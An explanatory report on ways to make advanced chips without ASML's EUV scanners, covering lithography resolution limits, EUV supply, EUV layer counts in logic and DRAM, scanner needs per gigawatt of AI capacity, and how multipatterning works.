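# Making advanced chips without ASML's EUV scanners

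## What lithography limits and what a way around EUV must deliver

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, usually with light. The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit on a chip and the less energy each one uses, so the printing tool largely determines how advanced a chip can be. Makers of the most advanced chips print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). The older method, deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV), uses light of 193 or 248 nm and still prints most layers of even the newest chips.

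The Dutch company ASML makes all the EUV scanners that chipmakers can buy, and it expects demand to exceed its output in 2027 and 2028. Several ways around the shortage are in use or in development. Chipmakers can expose the same layer several times with DUV scanners, stamp the pattern into the wafer (nanoimprint) or draw it with electron beams. Other groups are working on new radiation sources, and China is developing its own scanners. Chipmakers can also avoid the finest patterns by making more chips of an older generation or joining several chips in one package.

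### How a chip layer is made

A wafer is a disc of silicon, 300 mm across in advanced factories. To build one layer, a chipmaker coats the wafer with a film, such as an insulator, and then with resist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A scanner shines light onto a mask, a plate that usually carries the pattern at four times its final size, and projects a reduced image onto the resist. DUV scanners project the image with lenses, but EUV scanners use mirrors and a reflective mask because glass absorbs their 13.5 nm light. The scanner exposes an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, sweeping the mask and wafer in opposite directions, and then steps to the next area until it has covered the wafer. Exposing the whole wafer once in this way is called a pass.

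A chemical developer then washes away the exposed resist (or, with some resists, the unexposed part), leaving openings through which a reactive gas etches the film. The chipmaker strips off the remaining resist, fills the etched trenches and holes with metal or another material, and polishes the surface flat so the next layer can go on top.

Chipmakers repeat this cycle for dozens of layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wiring above them. Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, that a 3 nm wafer takes about 70 masks, about 20 of them for EUV. He puts lithography at about 30% of the cost of an advanced logic chip. The industry calls a generation such as 7 nm or N3 a node. Node names no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip, and no line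 in the wiring of a 3 nm chip is 3 nm wide.

### How fine a scanner can print

The usual measure of fineness is pitch, the distance from one line of a repeating pattern to the next. Half of it, the half-pitch, is roughly the width of one line. The smallest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one pass is

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else, chiefly the angle of the illumination, the design of the mask and the quality of the resist.

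Chipmakers can lower k₁ only to 0.25. A mask with fine lines splits the light into separate beams. The sines of neighbouring beams' angles differ by λ/pitch, so finer lines spread the beams further apart. The optics must collect at least two beams, because a single beam carries no information about the spacing of the lines. Engineers can tilt the illumination to put one beam at each edge of the aperture, which makes the largest possible λ/pitch 2NA and the smallest half-pitch 0.25 × λ/NA. Production processes stay slightly above this limit, with a k₁ of around 0.28 for the most demanding DUV layers.

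After EUV scanners, the immersion scanner prints the finest features. It is a 193 nm DUV machine with water between the lens and the wafer. The aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but water bends light more strongly and allows an aperture of 1.35. The table applies the formula to this machine and to the two types of EUV scanner.

| Scanner | Wavelength | Aperture | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.28 | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
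| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 40 nm | 80 nm |
| Low-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 11.5 nm | 23 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.9 nm | 14 nm |

EUV's wavelength is 14 times shorter than immersion DUV's, but its mirrors gather a much narrower cone of light, so at an aperture of 0.33 the gain in resolution is about 3.5 times in theory and somewhat less in practice. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives the resolution of the low-NA machines as 13 nm, which corresponds to a k₁ of about 0.32. With a single exposure, even a perfect immersion process could not print a pitch below about 71 nm. Finer pitches with DUV require multipatterning, in which a chipmaker builds one layer from several exposures or extra film steps.

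### Why ASML's output acts as a ceiling

ASML (2026) said in its July call with investors that it will produce around 65 low-NA EUV scanners in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) gives 44 for 2025. ASML plans to raise capacity by about 30% in 2027 and is looking into a further 30% for 2028, which would mean roughly 85 and then 110 machines a year.

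This is faster than Patel expected in March. He forecast output of about 70 machines a year, rising to 80 the next year and a little over 100 by the end of the decade, a level ASML may now reach two years early. Each new machine also does more work than its predecessors, and ASML sells upgrades that speed up scanners already in the field. EUV capacity is therefore growing quite quickly by the standards of heavy equipment, but it is still too low for ASML's customers, some of whom want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

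Patel and ASML's management disagree about what limits how fast ASML can build EUV scanners. Patel thinks the main limit is the supply chain, above all Zeiss, the German firm that makes the mirrors, where he guesses that fewer than a thousand highly specialised people do the work. Sterling, in *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*, reports that JPMorgan analysts named assembly speed as the limit after meeting ASML's finance chief in September. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Zeiss was not holding the company back, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). If he is right, ASML has some room to speed up, because it can shorten assembly sooner than Zeiss could train new opticians. But the extra output under discussion is small, perhaps a dozen machines in 2028, and the first phase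 of ASML's new site in Eindhoven does not open until 2029.

ASML's earlier plans are a reason for caution. The company aimed to make 90 EUV systems a year by 2025–2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*, well above what it will ship. Weak orders may explain part of that gap, so it is not clear evidence that ASML could not have built the machines.

The ceiling also matters only if nothing else stops the growth of AI computing first. Patel expects other shortages to limit growth in 2026 and 2027, and ASML to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029. An analyst at the bank Jefferies, quoted in Khaleej Times, thinks financing and electricity for data centres could hold back demand for the scanners.

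### Six tests for a substitute

To replace an EUV pass, another method has to do well enough on resolution, overlay, defects, throughput, cost per good chip and years to reach volume production. ASML's machines are the standard of comparison for resolution, overlay and throughput. The figures below are the ratings listed by Tom's Hardware, except the immersion half-pitch, which is calculated from the formula.

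| | Immersion (NXT:2100i) | EUV (NXE:3800E) | EUV (NXE:3800F, due 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch in one pass | about 40 nm | 13 nm | 13 nm |
| Overlay | 1.3 nm | 0.9 to 1.1 nm | 0.9 nm or less |
| Wafers per hour | 295 | 195, or 230 with an upgrade | 260 |

**Resolution** is the easiest property to demonstrate, and announcements of new methods tend to lead with it. Evenly spaced parallel lines are a favourable case, but a circuit also needs line ends, corners and isolated holes, which usually blur before the lines do.

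**Overlay** is the error in position between a newly printed pattern and the layers below it. A hole meant to connect two wires must land on both, or the circuit breaks. Patel puts the tolerance between layers at about 3 nm. The scanner's own error must be smaller than this, because distortions of the mask and the wafer add to the total. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If a chipmaker splits one layer between two exposures and aligns each to the same layer below with an error of 1.3 nm, the two halves are misaligned with each other by about 1.8 nm.

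**Defects** determine yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If fatal defects fall at random with an average density D, a chip of area A collects A × D of them on average, and the probability that it collects none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

Large AI chips are difficult to make because expected yield falls exponentially with chip area. At an illustrative density of 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, a phone-sized chip of 1 cm² has a yield of 90%, while a chip that fills the whole 26 by 33 mm exposure area, as the largest AI processors nearly do, has a yield of 42%. Doubling the defect density lowers these yields to 82% and 18%. Real yields of large chips tend to be higher because defects cluster and designers include spare circuits to replace broken ones. Defect densities from successive steps add up, so a method that takes more steps per layer needs fewer defects per step to reach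 the same yield.

**Throughput** depends on how many wafers a tool exposes per hour, how much of the time it runs, and how many passes each layer takes. At its full rating, an immersion scanner that needs four passes for a layer finishes that layer on about 74 wafers an hour, while an upgraded EUV scanner that needs one pass finishes it on 230.

Ratings are optimistic, though. Patel assumes that an EUV scanner processes only 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives about 590,000 passes a year. At the rated 230 wafers an hour, it would make 1.8 million. He ignores speed improvements to simplify his calculation. Dose probably explains another part of the gap. Light arrives as individual photons, in numbers that vary at random, and an EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a 193 nm one, so the same dose contains far fewer of them. Halving the relative variation takes four times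 as many photons and, with a source of fixed power, about four times the exposure time. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, told the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering that he expects finer features to need more photons per square centimetre for this reason. A chipmaker can therefore reduce defects by accepting lower throughput, so a claim about either means little without the other.

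**Cost per good chip** combines these measures: it is the cost of processing a wafer divided by the number of working chips on it. About 60 chips of the full 26 by 33 mm size fit on a wafer, so the fall in yield from 42% to 18% cuts the number of good ones from about 25 to 11 and more than doubles the cost of each, even if the wafer costs no more. An EUV scanner costs about $200 million, according to Khaleej Times, but that price is spread over hundreds of thousands of wafers a year, so a much cheaper machine that spoils a tenth more of the chips may well be the worse purchase.

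**Years to volume** is the time from a working tool to a factory shipping products made with it. High-NA EUV shows how long this can take under good conditions, with an established supplier, a familiar light source and parts in common with the older model. In July 2026, ASML announced that Intel was using the machines on particular layers of some of its processors (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). Samsung plans to follow in 2028 and TSMC, the largest maker of AI chips, in 2030 or 2031, according to Tom's Hardware. A method with a new supplier and new materials will probably take longer. Even a standard scanner takes more than a year from order to delivery (Jacob, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, 2026).

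### A working chip, volume production and added capacity

Much of the disagreement about alternatives to EUV comes from treating three questions as one: whether a method can make a working chip, whether it can do so in volume, and whether it adds to the world's capacity soon enough to matter.

A single working device proves that a chip can be made. This requires adequate resolution and overlay, but the tool can be slow and most of the chips can fail. The Chinese foundry SMIC showed that this was possible at the 7 nm node when it made Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor using only DUV scanners. The yield of that process remains in question because nobody can tell from a finished phone how many chips the factory discarded.

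Volume production takes thousands of wafers a month at a steady yield, on tools that run nearly all the time. The evidence for it is yield figures over many months, measured uptime, and products on sale at a price that covers their cost. A government or company that cannot buy EUV scanners may accept a high cost per chip, so a method can reach volume production in one country even if it would not be commercially viable in another.

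A way around EUV adds less to world capacity if it uses equipment that EUV factories also need. DUV-only production needs immersion scanners, and so do factories with EUV, because by Patel's count some 50 of the 70 masks on a 3 nm wafer are not for EUV. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026, about as many as in 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports that their planned output will also fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. A new DUV-only line could therefore take scanners from an EUV line and raise world capacity by less than its own output.

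A substitute would have to do the work of 11 EUV scanners to add a tenth to the 110 that ASML may build in 2028. That means between 6.5 million wafer passes a year at Patel's speed and 20 million at the rated speed, plus any extra passes the substitute needs per layer. Patel counts 250 to 300 EUV scanners in use in early 2026 and expects about 700 by the end of the decade, when the equivalent of 11 more would add less than 2%.

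## Which chip layers and products use EUV

Chipmakers use EUV for the layers from the transistor contacts up through the first few levels of wiring. Most EUV exposures pattern contacts, wires and vias (the vertical links between wires) rather than the transistors themselves, according to SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries*. The wiring above those levels needs only DUV, and many products can be made entirely with DUV.

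### From the transistors to the top wires

Up to the 3 nm generation, the channel of a transistor is an upright fin of silicon. Fins are long parallel lines, and their pitch on TSMC's N5 is 28 nm (Patel and Ahmad, 2022, *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*). An immersion scanner cannot print that pitch in one exposure, but regular lines suit self-aligned patterning, in which the chipmaker prints coarse lines, deposits thin films on their sidewalls and keeps the films as finer lines. Doing this once halves the pitch (self-aligned double patterning, SADP), and doing it twice quarters it (self-aligned quadruple patterning, SAQP). Ahmad and Wagner cut open a phone processor made by SMIC and inferred that its fins, which have a 32 nm pitch, began as a printed pattern with a 128 nm pitch (2026, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*).

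TSMC's N2 replaces the fin with nanosheets, which are stacked horizontal sheets of silicon. Chipmakers form the stack by growing films, so the change does not by itself require finer printing.

Gates cross the fins at right angles. Their pitch is 57 nm on N6, 51 nm on N5 and 45 nm on N3B, TSMC's first 3 nm process. SADP can reach all of these pitches from a pattern that an immersion scanner can print, but TSMC still listed EUV-based gate patterning among N5's features at a 2019 conference covered by SemiWiki. TSMC probably used EUV for the cuts that divide the gates rather than for the gate lines themselves. Fins and gates must end at exact places, and the cuts are small, irregularly placed shapes that sidewall films cannot produce.

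Contacts and vias pose the same problem because each is a hole whose position depends on the circuit. TSMC uses EUV on N5 for cuts, contacts, vias and metal lines, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm*.

The industry numbers the wiring levels upward from M0. On N5, M0 has a pitch of 28 nm and M2 a pitch of 35 nm, while both pitches are about 40 nm on N7. The short wires on these levels join neighbouring transistors and now limit density more than the transistors do, according to Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, which concludes that shrinking the lowest metal levels further requires EUV.

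Higher wires are much coarser. In the SMIC processor, Ahmad and Wagner measured pitches of 80 to 82 nm at M4 to M6, 128 nm at M7 to M10 and 148 nm at M11. The top two levels have pitches of 1,920 and 4,600 nm. These wires carry signals and power over longer distances, and thicker wires have less resistance, so packing them tightly gains little. Designers of advanced nodes set the finest of these levels at the limit of a single DUV exposure, about 80 nm. Using EUV there would replace one DUV exposure with a more expensive EUV exposure.

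### Layer counts by node

TSMC made N7 entirely with DUV and first used EUV in production on N7+ in 2019. The table gives the published EUV layer counts for its nodes.

| TSMC node | EUV layers |
|---|---|
| N7 | 0 |
| N7+ | 4 or 5 |
| N6 | about 5 |
| N5 | more than 10; 14; 15 |
| N3B | more than 20; 25 |
| N3E | 19 |
| N2 | no reliable total |

CDRinfo's *TSMC Tapes out First 5nm Chip, Outlines Packaging Techniques* and Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology* both list up to four EUV layers for N7+. Scotten Jones, who runs a chip-process cost modelling business, estimated on SemiWiki that it has about five. N6, a revision of N7, is also usually counted as having five.

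TSMC said only that N5 has more than ten EUV layers. CDRinfo and AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* give a figure of up to 14, and Jones estimated about 15. Patel and Ahmad describe N3B's 25 EUV layers as almost double N5's number, which would be consistent with 13 or 14 on N5.

At 3 nm, the counts refer to exposures rather than physical layers. Patel and Ahmad write that TSMC exposed six levels of N3B more than once with EUV: the contacts, two via levels and the three lowest metal levels. On N3E, which relaxed the pitches to improve yield, TSMC went back to one exposure for each. Removing one exposure from each of the six would account for the whole drop from 25 to 19. However, TSMC itself mentioned only three such layers, so it may have saved the other three exposures elsewhere. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* also gives 25 for the original N3, but its figure comes partly from SemiAnalysis,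 where Patel and Ahmad published theirs, so it is weak confirmation.

TSMC has printed the first metal level of N2 with one EUV exposure and one etch, which saves several EUV masks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process*. The total number of EUV layers will probably still rise, judging by Samsung's processes. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024), citing a Korean press report, puts the number of EUV layers at 20 for Samsung's 3 nm process, in the high twenties for 2 nm and above 30 for 1.4 nm.

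### Where EUV saves masks and where it is hard to replace

The main benefit of EUV on N6 is a simpler process with fewer masks, which TSMC credits for N6's better yield. A designer can move an N7 chip to N6 without changing its size, and a factory without EUV can make the same chip on N7.

TSMC reported in its conference paper that each EUV layer in N5 replaces more than four immersion layers, but its speaker lowered this to more than three. Both figures compare N5 with a hypothetical version of the node that relies on multipatterning. Jones estimated that the real N5 uses 70 masks, against 78 for N7. Replacing 10 to 14 EUV masks with three or four immersion masks each would raise N5's total to between 90 and 112. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, interpreted TSMC's data similarly and estimated more than 100.

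According to James in *Semiconductor Digest*, EUV can pattern a metal layer with a pitch of about 30 nm in one exposure, while DUV needs either SAQP or three separate exposures, plus a couple of masks for the cuts. Chen (2024) notes in *Application-Specific Lithography* that, at the same conference, TSMC also showed a 5 nm cell layout for DUV patterning. DUV could therefore match N5's density in theory, but it would need 20 to 40 extra masks, each of which adds defects and alignment errors. Without EUV, SMIC has so far matched the density of N6, but not that of N5.

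Below N5, lines are still easier to make without EUV than holes. SAQP can turn a printed pitch of 80 nm into 20 nm, but holes are packed closely in two directions. If a single DUV exposure can place holes no closer than about 80 nm apart, a full square grid takes roughly (80 / pitch)² exposures, or four at a pitch of 40 nm and eight at 28 nm. Real circuits leave many positions empty and need fewer, but TSMC had to expose some of these levels twice on N3B even with EUV. No chipmaker sells chips of N3 density made without EUV. The contacts, lowest vias and cuts of N3 and later nodes are the layers where DUV cannot practically replace EUV today. The limit is how many well-aligned exposures a factory can manage at a tolerable yield, so a chipmaker with no other choice might push DUV further than TSMC would.

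### DRAM and high-bandwidth memory

Makers of DRAM, the working memory of computers, have adopted EUV later and on fewer layers than logic makers because DRAM's repetitive layout suits self-aligned patterning. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as charge in a capacitor, which a single transistor connects to a wire, and the same cell repeats billions of times.

Choe (2025), of the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, measured nearly identical dimensions in three makers' DRAM. The pitch was 23.4 to 24.0 nm for the strips of silicon that hold the transistors, 32.6 to 34.0 nm for the word lines that switch them, and 37.6 to 39.0 nm for the bit lines that read them. SAQP can produce all of these pitches from a DUV exposure.

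DRAM makers label their recent generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. Micron uses Greek letters, and its 1-gamma corresponds to 1c. The three largest makers have chosen very different amounts of EUV:

- Samsung began using EUV in memory in 2020. TrendForce gives up to seven layers for 1c, but Lee (2025) reported that Samsung had cut its planned number by 30% to improve yield. If the plan was seven, about five remain.
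- SK hynix used EUV on one layer of 1a, four layers of 1b and five or more of 1c, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*.
- Micron used none before 1-gamma, its first production DRAM with EUV, as TechInsights' *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM* records. Lee reports that 1-gamma has just one EUV layer.

Micron's record is good evidence that the choice to use EUV in DRAM depends largely on cost. In a TechInsights comparison of the 1z generation, reported by The Elec, Samsung's memory cell was only 3.4% smaller than Micron's. Micron then developed two more generations before adding EUV. A Samsung official told Lee that people inside the company considered its introduction of EUV in DRAM unreasonable.

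The Chinese DRAM maker CXMT uses no EUV. Ahmad and Wagner put the density of its G4 generation at about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre, close to other makers' 1z generation. That is three generations behind 1c, but Micron reached 1b without EUV, so the lack of scanners cannot be the only reason CXMT is behind.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI processors use, is a stack of DRAM chips with a very wide connection to the processor. Those chips need as many EUV layers as other DRAM of the same generation. Samsung plans to build HBM4 from 1c DRAM, according to TrendForce, and TechInsights' *SK hynix D1c DRAM Node Analysis* links SK hynix's 1c to the later HBM4E and HBM5. HBM also holds only a quarter to a third as many bits per unit of wafer area as ordinary DRAM, according to Patel's interviewer, whose figure Patel broadly accepted. Each bit of HBM therefore needs three to four times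 as much EUV processing.

AI systems could save EUV passes by using ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, but Patel thinks this is a poor trade. By his figures, an HBM4 stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while DDR5 along the same length of chip edge delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, so a processor using DDR5 would sit idle waiting for data. He concedes that AI companies could offer a slower, much cheaper service, but he doubts that customers with valuable work would choose it.

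EUV use in DRAM will probably rise through 2030. *ASML Investor Day takeaways* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that ASML told investors it expected the number of EUV exposures to rise from 5 in 2025 to between 7 and 10 in 2030. ASML has an interest in that forecast, and Samsung's retreat came a few months after it. Three-dimensional DRAM, which stacks the cells, would yield many more bits per EUV pass, but makers will have to refit their factories to produce it. Patel expects it only at the end of the decade or early in the next.

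### Products that need no EUV

NAND flash, the storage in solid-state drives, already went through that change. Manufacturers add capacity by stacking more layers of cells and running vertical channels through them, as SemiAnalysis' *Interconnects Beyond Copper* explains, so they do not need ever finer lines. Lithography makes up only 10 to 12% of a NAND factory's equipment cost, the lowest share among the main types of advanced chip, according to Patel and Ahmad's *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand* (2022).

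Interposers, the slabs that carry wiring between chips in one package, have lines at least hundreds of nanometres wide, which a single DUV exposure can easily print. Power chips need large transistors to withstand the high currents and voltages they switch.

Many networking chips can do without EUV, but some of the newest use a good deal of it. TSMC lists networking and solid-state drives among the uses of N6, whose few EUV layers mostly reduce the number of masks, so a maker could return such chips to N7 with little loss. But Patel expects most of Nvidia's switches and network adapters to be on 3 nm by the end of 2026, so the chips that connect AI processors compete with those processors for the same wafers.

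### Passes and scanners for one gigawatt

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation of AI processors, takes about 55,000 wafers of N3, 6,000 of N5 and 170,000 of DRAM. At 20 EUV passes per wafer, he calculates 1.1 million passes for N3, and he puts the total for all three at roughly 2 million. He does not break down the rest, but the published layer counts give a total close to his.

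| Wafers | Number | EUV passes each | Total passes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 | 54% |
| N5 | 6,000 | 14 | 84,000 | 4% |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 5 | 850,000 | 42% |
| All | 231,000 | | 2,034,000 | 100% |

Logic accounts for nearly three fifths of the passes and memory for the rest. The logic figure is fairly firm, since using N3E's 19 layers instead of 20 lowers the total by less than 3%. The memory figure depends heavily on the supplier. The total would fall by a third, to about 1.35 million, if every DRAM wafer used Micron's single EUV layer, and rise to about 2.9 million if every wafer used ten, the top of ASML's forecast.

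Memory may be the easiest place to save EUV capacity, because Micron has already shown that competitive DRAM can be made with very little EUV. But each EUV pass that a memory maker gives up requires several more DUV exposures or film steps, and immersion scanners are also in short supply.

If each scanner processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, as Patel assumes, 2 million passes occupy about three and a half scanners for a year. The same scanners can process the wafers for another gigawatt the next year. That averages 65 wafers an hour per scanner over the whole year, less than a third of the 220 an hour at which ASML rates the NXE:3800E.

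The next table keeps the 2 million passes and the 90% running time and changes only the speed. The rates of 160, 220 and 260 are Tom's Hardware's listed ratings for the NXE:3600D, the 3800E and the upcoming 3800F, and 110 is half the 3800E's rating. The last column uses Patel's forecast of 700 scanners by the end of the decade and assumes, as his calculation does, that all of them go to AI.

| Wafers per hour | Passes per scanner per year | Scanners per gigawatt a year | Gigawatts a year from 700 scanners |
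|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.59 million | 3.4 | 210 |
| 110 | 0.87 million | 2.3 | 300 |
| 160 | 1.26 million | 1.6 | 440 |
| 220 | 1.73 million | 1.2 | 610 |
| 260 | 2.05 million | 1.0 | 720 |

The choice of speed can therefore more than triple the ceiling. Real speeds differ widely between factories, mainly because they use different doses of light. Jones had heard in 2019 that TSMC's lower dose gave it more than twice Samsung's throughput. *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (Shilov, 2024) reports that TSMC said it had doubled the number of wafers per scanner per day between 2019 and 2023, partly by adjusting the dose and the resist.

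TSMC's output offers a rough check on Patel's figure of 65 wafers an hour per scanner. Patel and Ahmad put TSMC's N5 capacity at well over 120,000 wafers a month in 2022, and Patel's interviewer assumed 150,000 a month for 3 nm. At 14 EUV passes per N5 wafer and 20 per 3 nm wafer, that makes 56 million passes a year. Shilov puts TSMC's share of the world's EUV scanners at 56%. If there are 250 to 300 scanners worldwide, each of TSMC's averages about 40 wafers an hour round the clock. This estimate leaves out N6 and N2, and it counts scanners that are still being installed or are used for development. Even if the missing nodes added 50% more passes, the average would be 57 to 69 wafers an hour, close to Patel's figure.

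His figure therefore looks too low for a new scanner in steady production but reasonable for the average machine in today's fleet. It is probably too low for 2030, when more than half of the scanners will be recent models rated at 220 wafers an hour or more. If average output rises by about half as these machines arrive, each gigawatt will require about 2.3 scanners. At that rate, 700 scanners could supply about 300 gigawatts a year instead of Patel's 200, if none of their capacity were used for phones, computers and other products.

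## How multipatterning prints lines finer than the scanner can

Chipmakers use two kinds of methods to make a pitch finer than about 80 nm, the limit for a single exposure on an immersion scanner. In repeated litho-etch, they print several coarse patterns into the same layer, each fitting into the gaps of the others. In self-aligned patterning, they make the finer lines from films on the sidewalls of coarser ones. Advanced DUV processes combine the two, using films to make the lines and extra exposures to cut them to length.

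### Splitting the pattern between masks

In litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE), engineers split the pattern between two masks so that neighbouring lines are never on the same one. They print the first mask's lines in resist and etch them into a hard mask, a durable film that stores the pattern. They then strip the resist, apply a fresh coat, and print and etch the second mask's lines between the first. A final etch transfers the combined pattern into the layer below. Two patterns with an 80 nm pitch combine into one with a 40 nm pitch, and a third mask (LELELE) could in principle reduce the pitch to 27 nm.

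Any overlay error between the exposures changes the gaps between lines by the same amount. At a 40 nm pitch, lines and gaps are about 20 nm wide. If the second set of lines lands 3 nm too far to the right, the gaps alternate between 23 and 17 nm. The narrow gaps increase the electrical coupling between wires and make the insulation more likely to break down.

*Methods of Forming Semiconductor Structures* (2026), a patent application, describes a common remedy called self-aligned LELE (SALELE). Before making the second set of lines, the chipmaker covers the sidewalls of the first set with a thin film. The film separates the two sets, so its thickness fixes the gap even if the second mask is slightly out of place. Chipmakers usually deposit the film one atomic layer at a time, which makes its thickness very uniform. SALELE still needs a separate exposure for each set of lines, so the finest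 pitch it can reach with DUV is 38 to 40 nm.

### Turning sidewalls into lines

SADP needs only one exposure to make its lines. The coarse printed line, called the mandrel or core, temporarily supports the film. The steps below use SAQP, which repeats the process, to turn a printed pitch of 128 nm into fins with a pitch of 32 nm. The widths are illustrative, chosen so that the final lines are evenly spaced.

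1. Print mandrels 40 nm wide at a pitch of 128 nm, leaving gaps of 88 nm, and etch them into a film.
2. Deposit a second film, 24 nm thick, over the tops, sides and gaps.
3. Etch straight down until the film is gone from the flat surfaces. It remains on the sidewalls as spacers.
4. Remove the mandrels. The spacers now stand 24 nm wide with gaps of 40 nm, a pitch of 64 nm. SADP ends here.
5. Etch the spacer pattern into another film underneath, which creates new mandrels 24 nm wide, and remove the old spacers.
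6. Deposit a film 8 nm thick, etch it back and remove the new mandrels. The remaining lines are 8 nm wide with gaps of 24 nm, a pitch of 32 nm.
7. Etch the silicon between the lines to form the fins.

The scanner can easily print 128 nm, which is far above its limit. The film thicknesses and the mandrel width set the final spacing, and overlay does not affect it.

Ahmad and Wagner inferred this sequence for SMIC's N+3 process by looking for one printed pattern that would explain the fins in both the processor cores and the on-chip memory. On their own, the fins in the cores would also fit mandrels whose pitch alternated between 120 and 110 nm, but Ahmad and Wagner considered that approach complex and unusual. Their preferred explanation is plausible but not exact, because they measured 78 and 88 nm between some neighbouring pairs of fins, and neither distance is a multiple of 32 nm.

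### Why the lines need cuts

The film coats every side of a mandrel, so each spacer is a closed loop. The loop's long sides form two parallel lines of the same width. The loop cannot form an isolated hole or a short wire next to a long one. The chipmaker therefore has to cut off the ends of the loops and then divide the long lines into the pieces the circuit needs.

A cut mask removes part of a line. Wiring more often needs a block mask, which covers part of a wire's trench so the etch cannot open it. The unetched part forms an insulating gap between two wire ends.

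In *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* (2017), the Belgian research institute imec compared three ways to make a metal layer with a 32 nm pitch. The table counts the main steps up to and including the etch into the final hard mask, assuming that each block exposure needs its own carbon film and etch. It leaves out the starting films, resist, cleaning and measurement.

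| Route | Exposures | Added films | Etches and removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAQP lines, three immersion block masks | 4 DUV | 5 | 12 |
| SAQP lines, one EUV block mask | 1 DUV, 1 EUV | 3 | 10 |
| Lines and gaps together in EUV | 1 EUV | 0 | 1 |

Much of the extra work therefore takes place outside the scanner, in deposition and etching machines. Imec expected a much smaller gap in cost than in steps. It estimated that using EUV for the blocks and vias would cut costs by 20% compared with the all-immersion route, and that printing the whole metal layer in one EUV exposure would save another 3%. EUV scanners were slower and less proven then, so the savings are probably larger with today's machines.

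Other estimates of the mask count vary with how tightly the line ends are packed. Tech Design Forum's *Samsung couples EUV with DTCO for 7nm shrink* (2018) reports a Samsung researcher's statement that multipatterning might have needed as many as five masks for one layer at 7 nm. Semiconductor Engineering's *Advanced lithography Moore's Law moves on* gives nine masks for one level with features of about 12 nm, with one for the SAQP lines and eight for the cuts. Chipmakers can add cut masks as long as they align each one accurately enough.

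### Edge placement error

A cut can fail because it is in the wrong place or because it is the wrong size. Edge placement error, the distance between where an edge should be and where it is, combines both. A feature that is 2 nm too wide but perfectly centred has an error of 1 nm at each edge.

In *Overlay and Edge Placement Error Metrology in the Era of Stochastics*, Mack and Adel (2023) work through an example of an EUV cut across lines made by SAQP. The lines and gaps are each 14 nm wide, for a pitch of 28 nm, and the cut measures 28 nm across the line. Each edge of the cut should fall halfway across a gap. It can then shift 7 nm in one direction before the cut fails to sever the line, or 7 nm in the other before the cut damages the neighbouring line. When lines and gaps are equally wide, this margin is a quarter of the pitch.

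The overlap on one side of the line is

overlap = (cut width − line width) / 2 − overlay error

If the errors are independent, their variances add:

σ² = ¼ (σ²_cut width + σ²_line width) + σ²_position

The next table uses values that Mack and Adel consider reasonable, although real processes differ. Local errors are random differences between neighbouring features, caused largely by chance in how the resist absorbs and responds to light.

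| Source of error | Standard deviation (nm) | Contribution to σ² (nm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the cut | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Width of the line | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Overlay remaining after correction | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Local position of the cut | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Local position of the line | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.27 | 1.62 |

The 7 nm margin is 5.5 times the total standard deviation, so about 40 cuts in a billion fail to sever the line. If the whole cut pattern shifts by 2 nm, the failure rate rises about a thousandfold, to 44 in a million. Mack and Adel calculate that when the position errors have a combined standard deviation of 1.0 nm, the average overlay can vary over a range of only 2 nm before more than one cut in a million fails. Raising the standard deviation to 1.2 nm shrinks that range to 0.5 nm.

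At the 32 nm pitch, imec had a margin of 8 nm and measured a local variation of about 6 nm (three standard deviations). It judged the margin sufficient if other errors stayed small. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, 8 nm is only four standard deviations, and about 60 block ends in a million would fall outside the margin. That is too many for a chip with millions of them, though scanners have improved since. Immersion cuts are less affected by random photon variation than EUV cuts, but splitting them among three masks requires three separate alignments.

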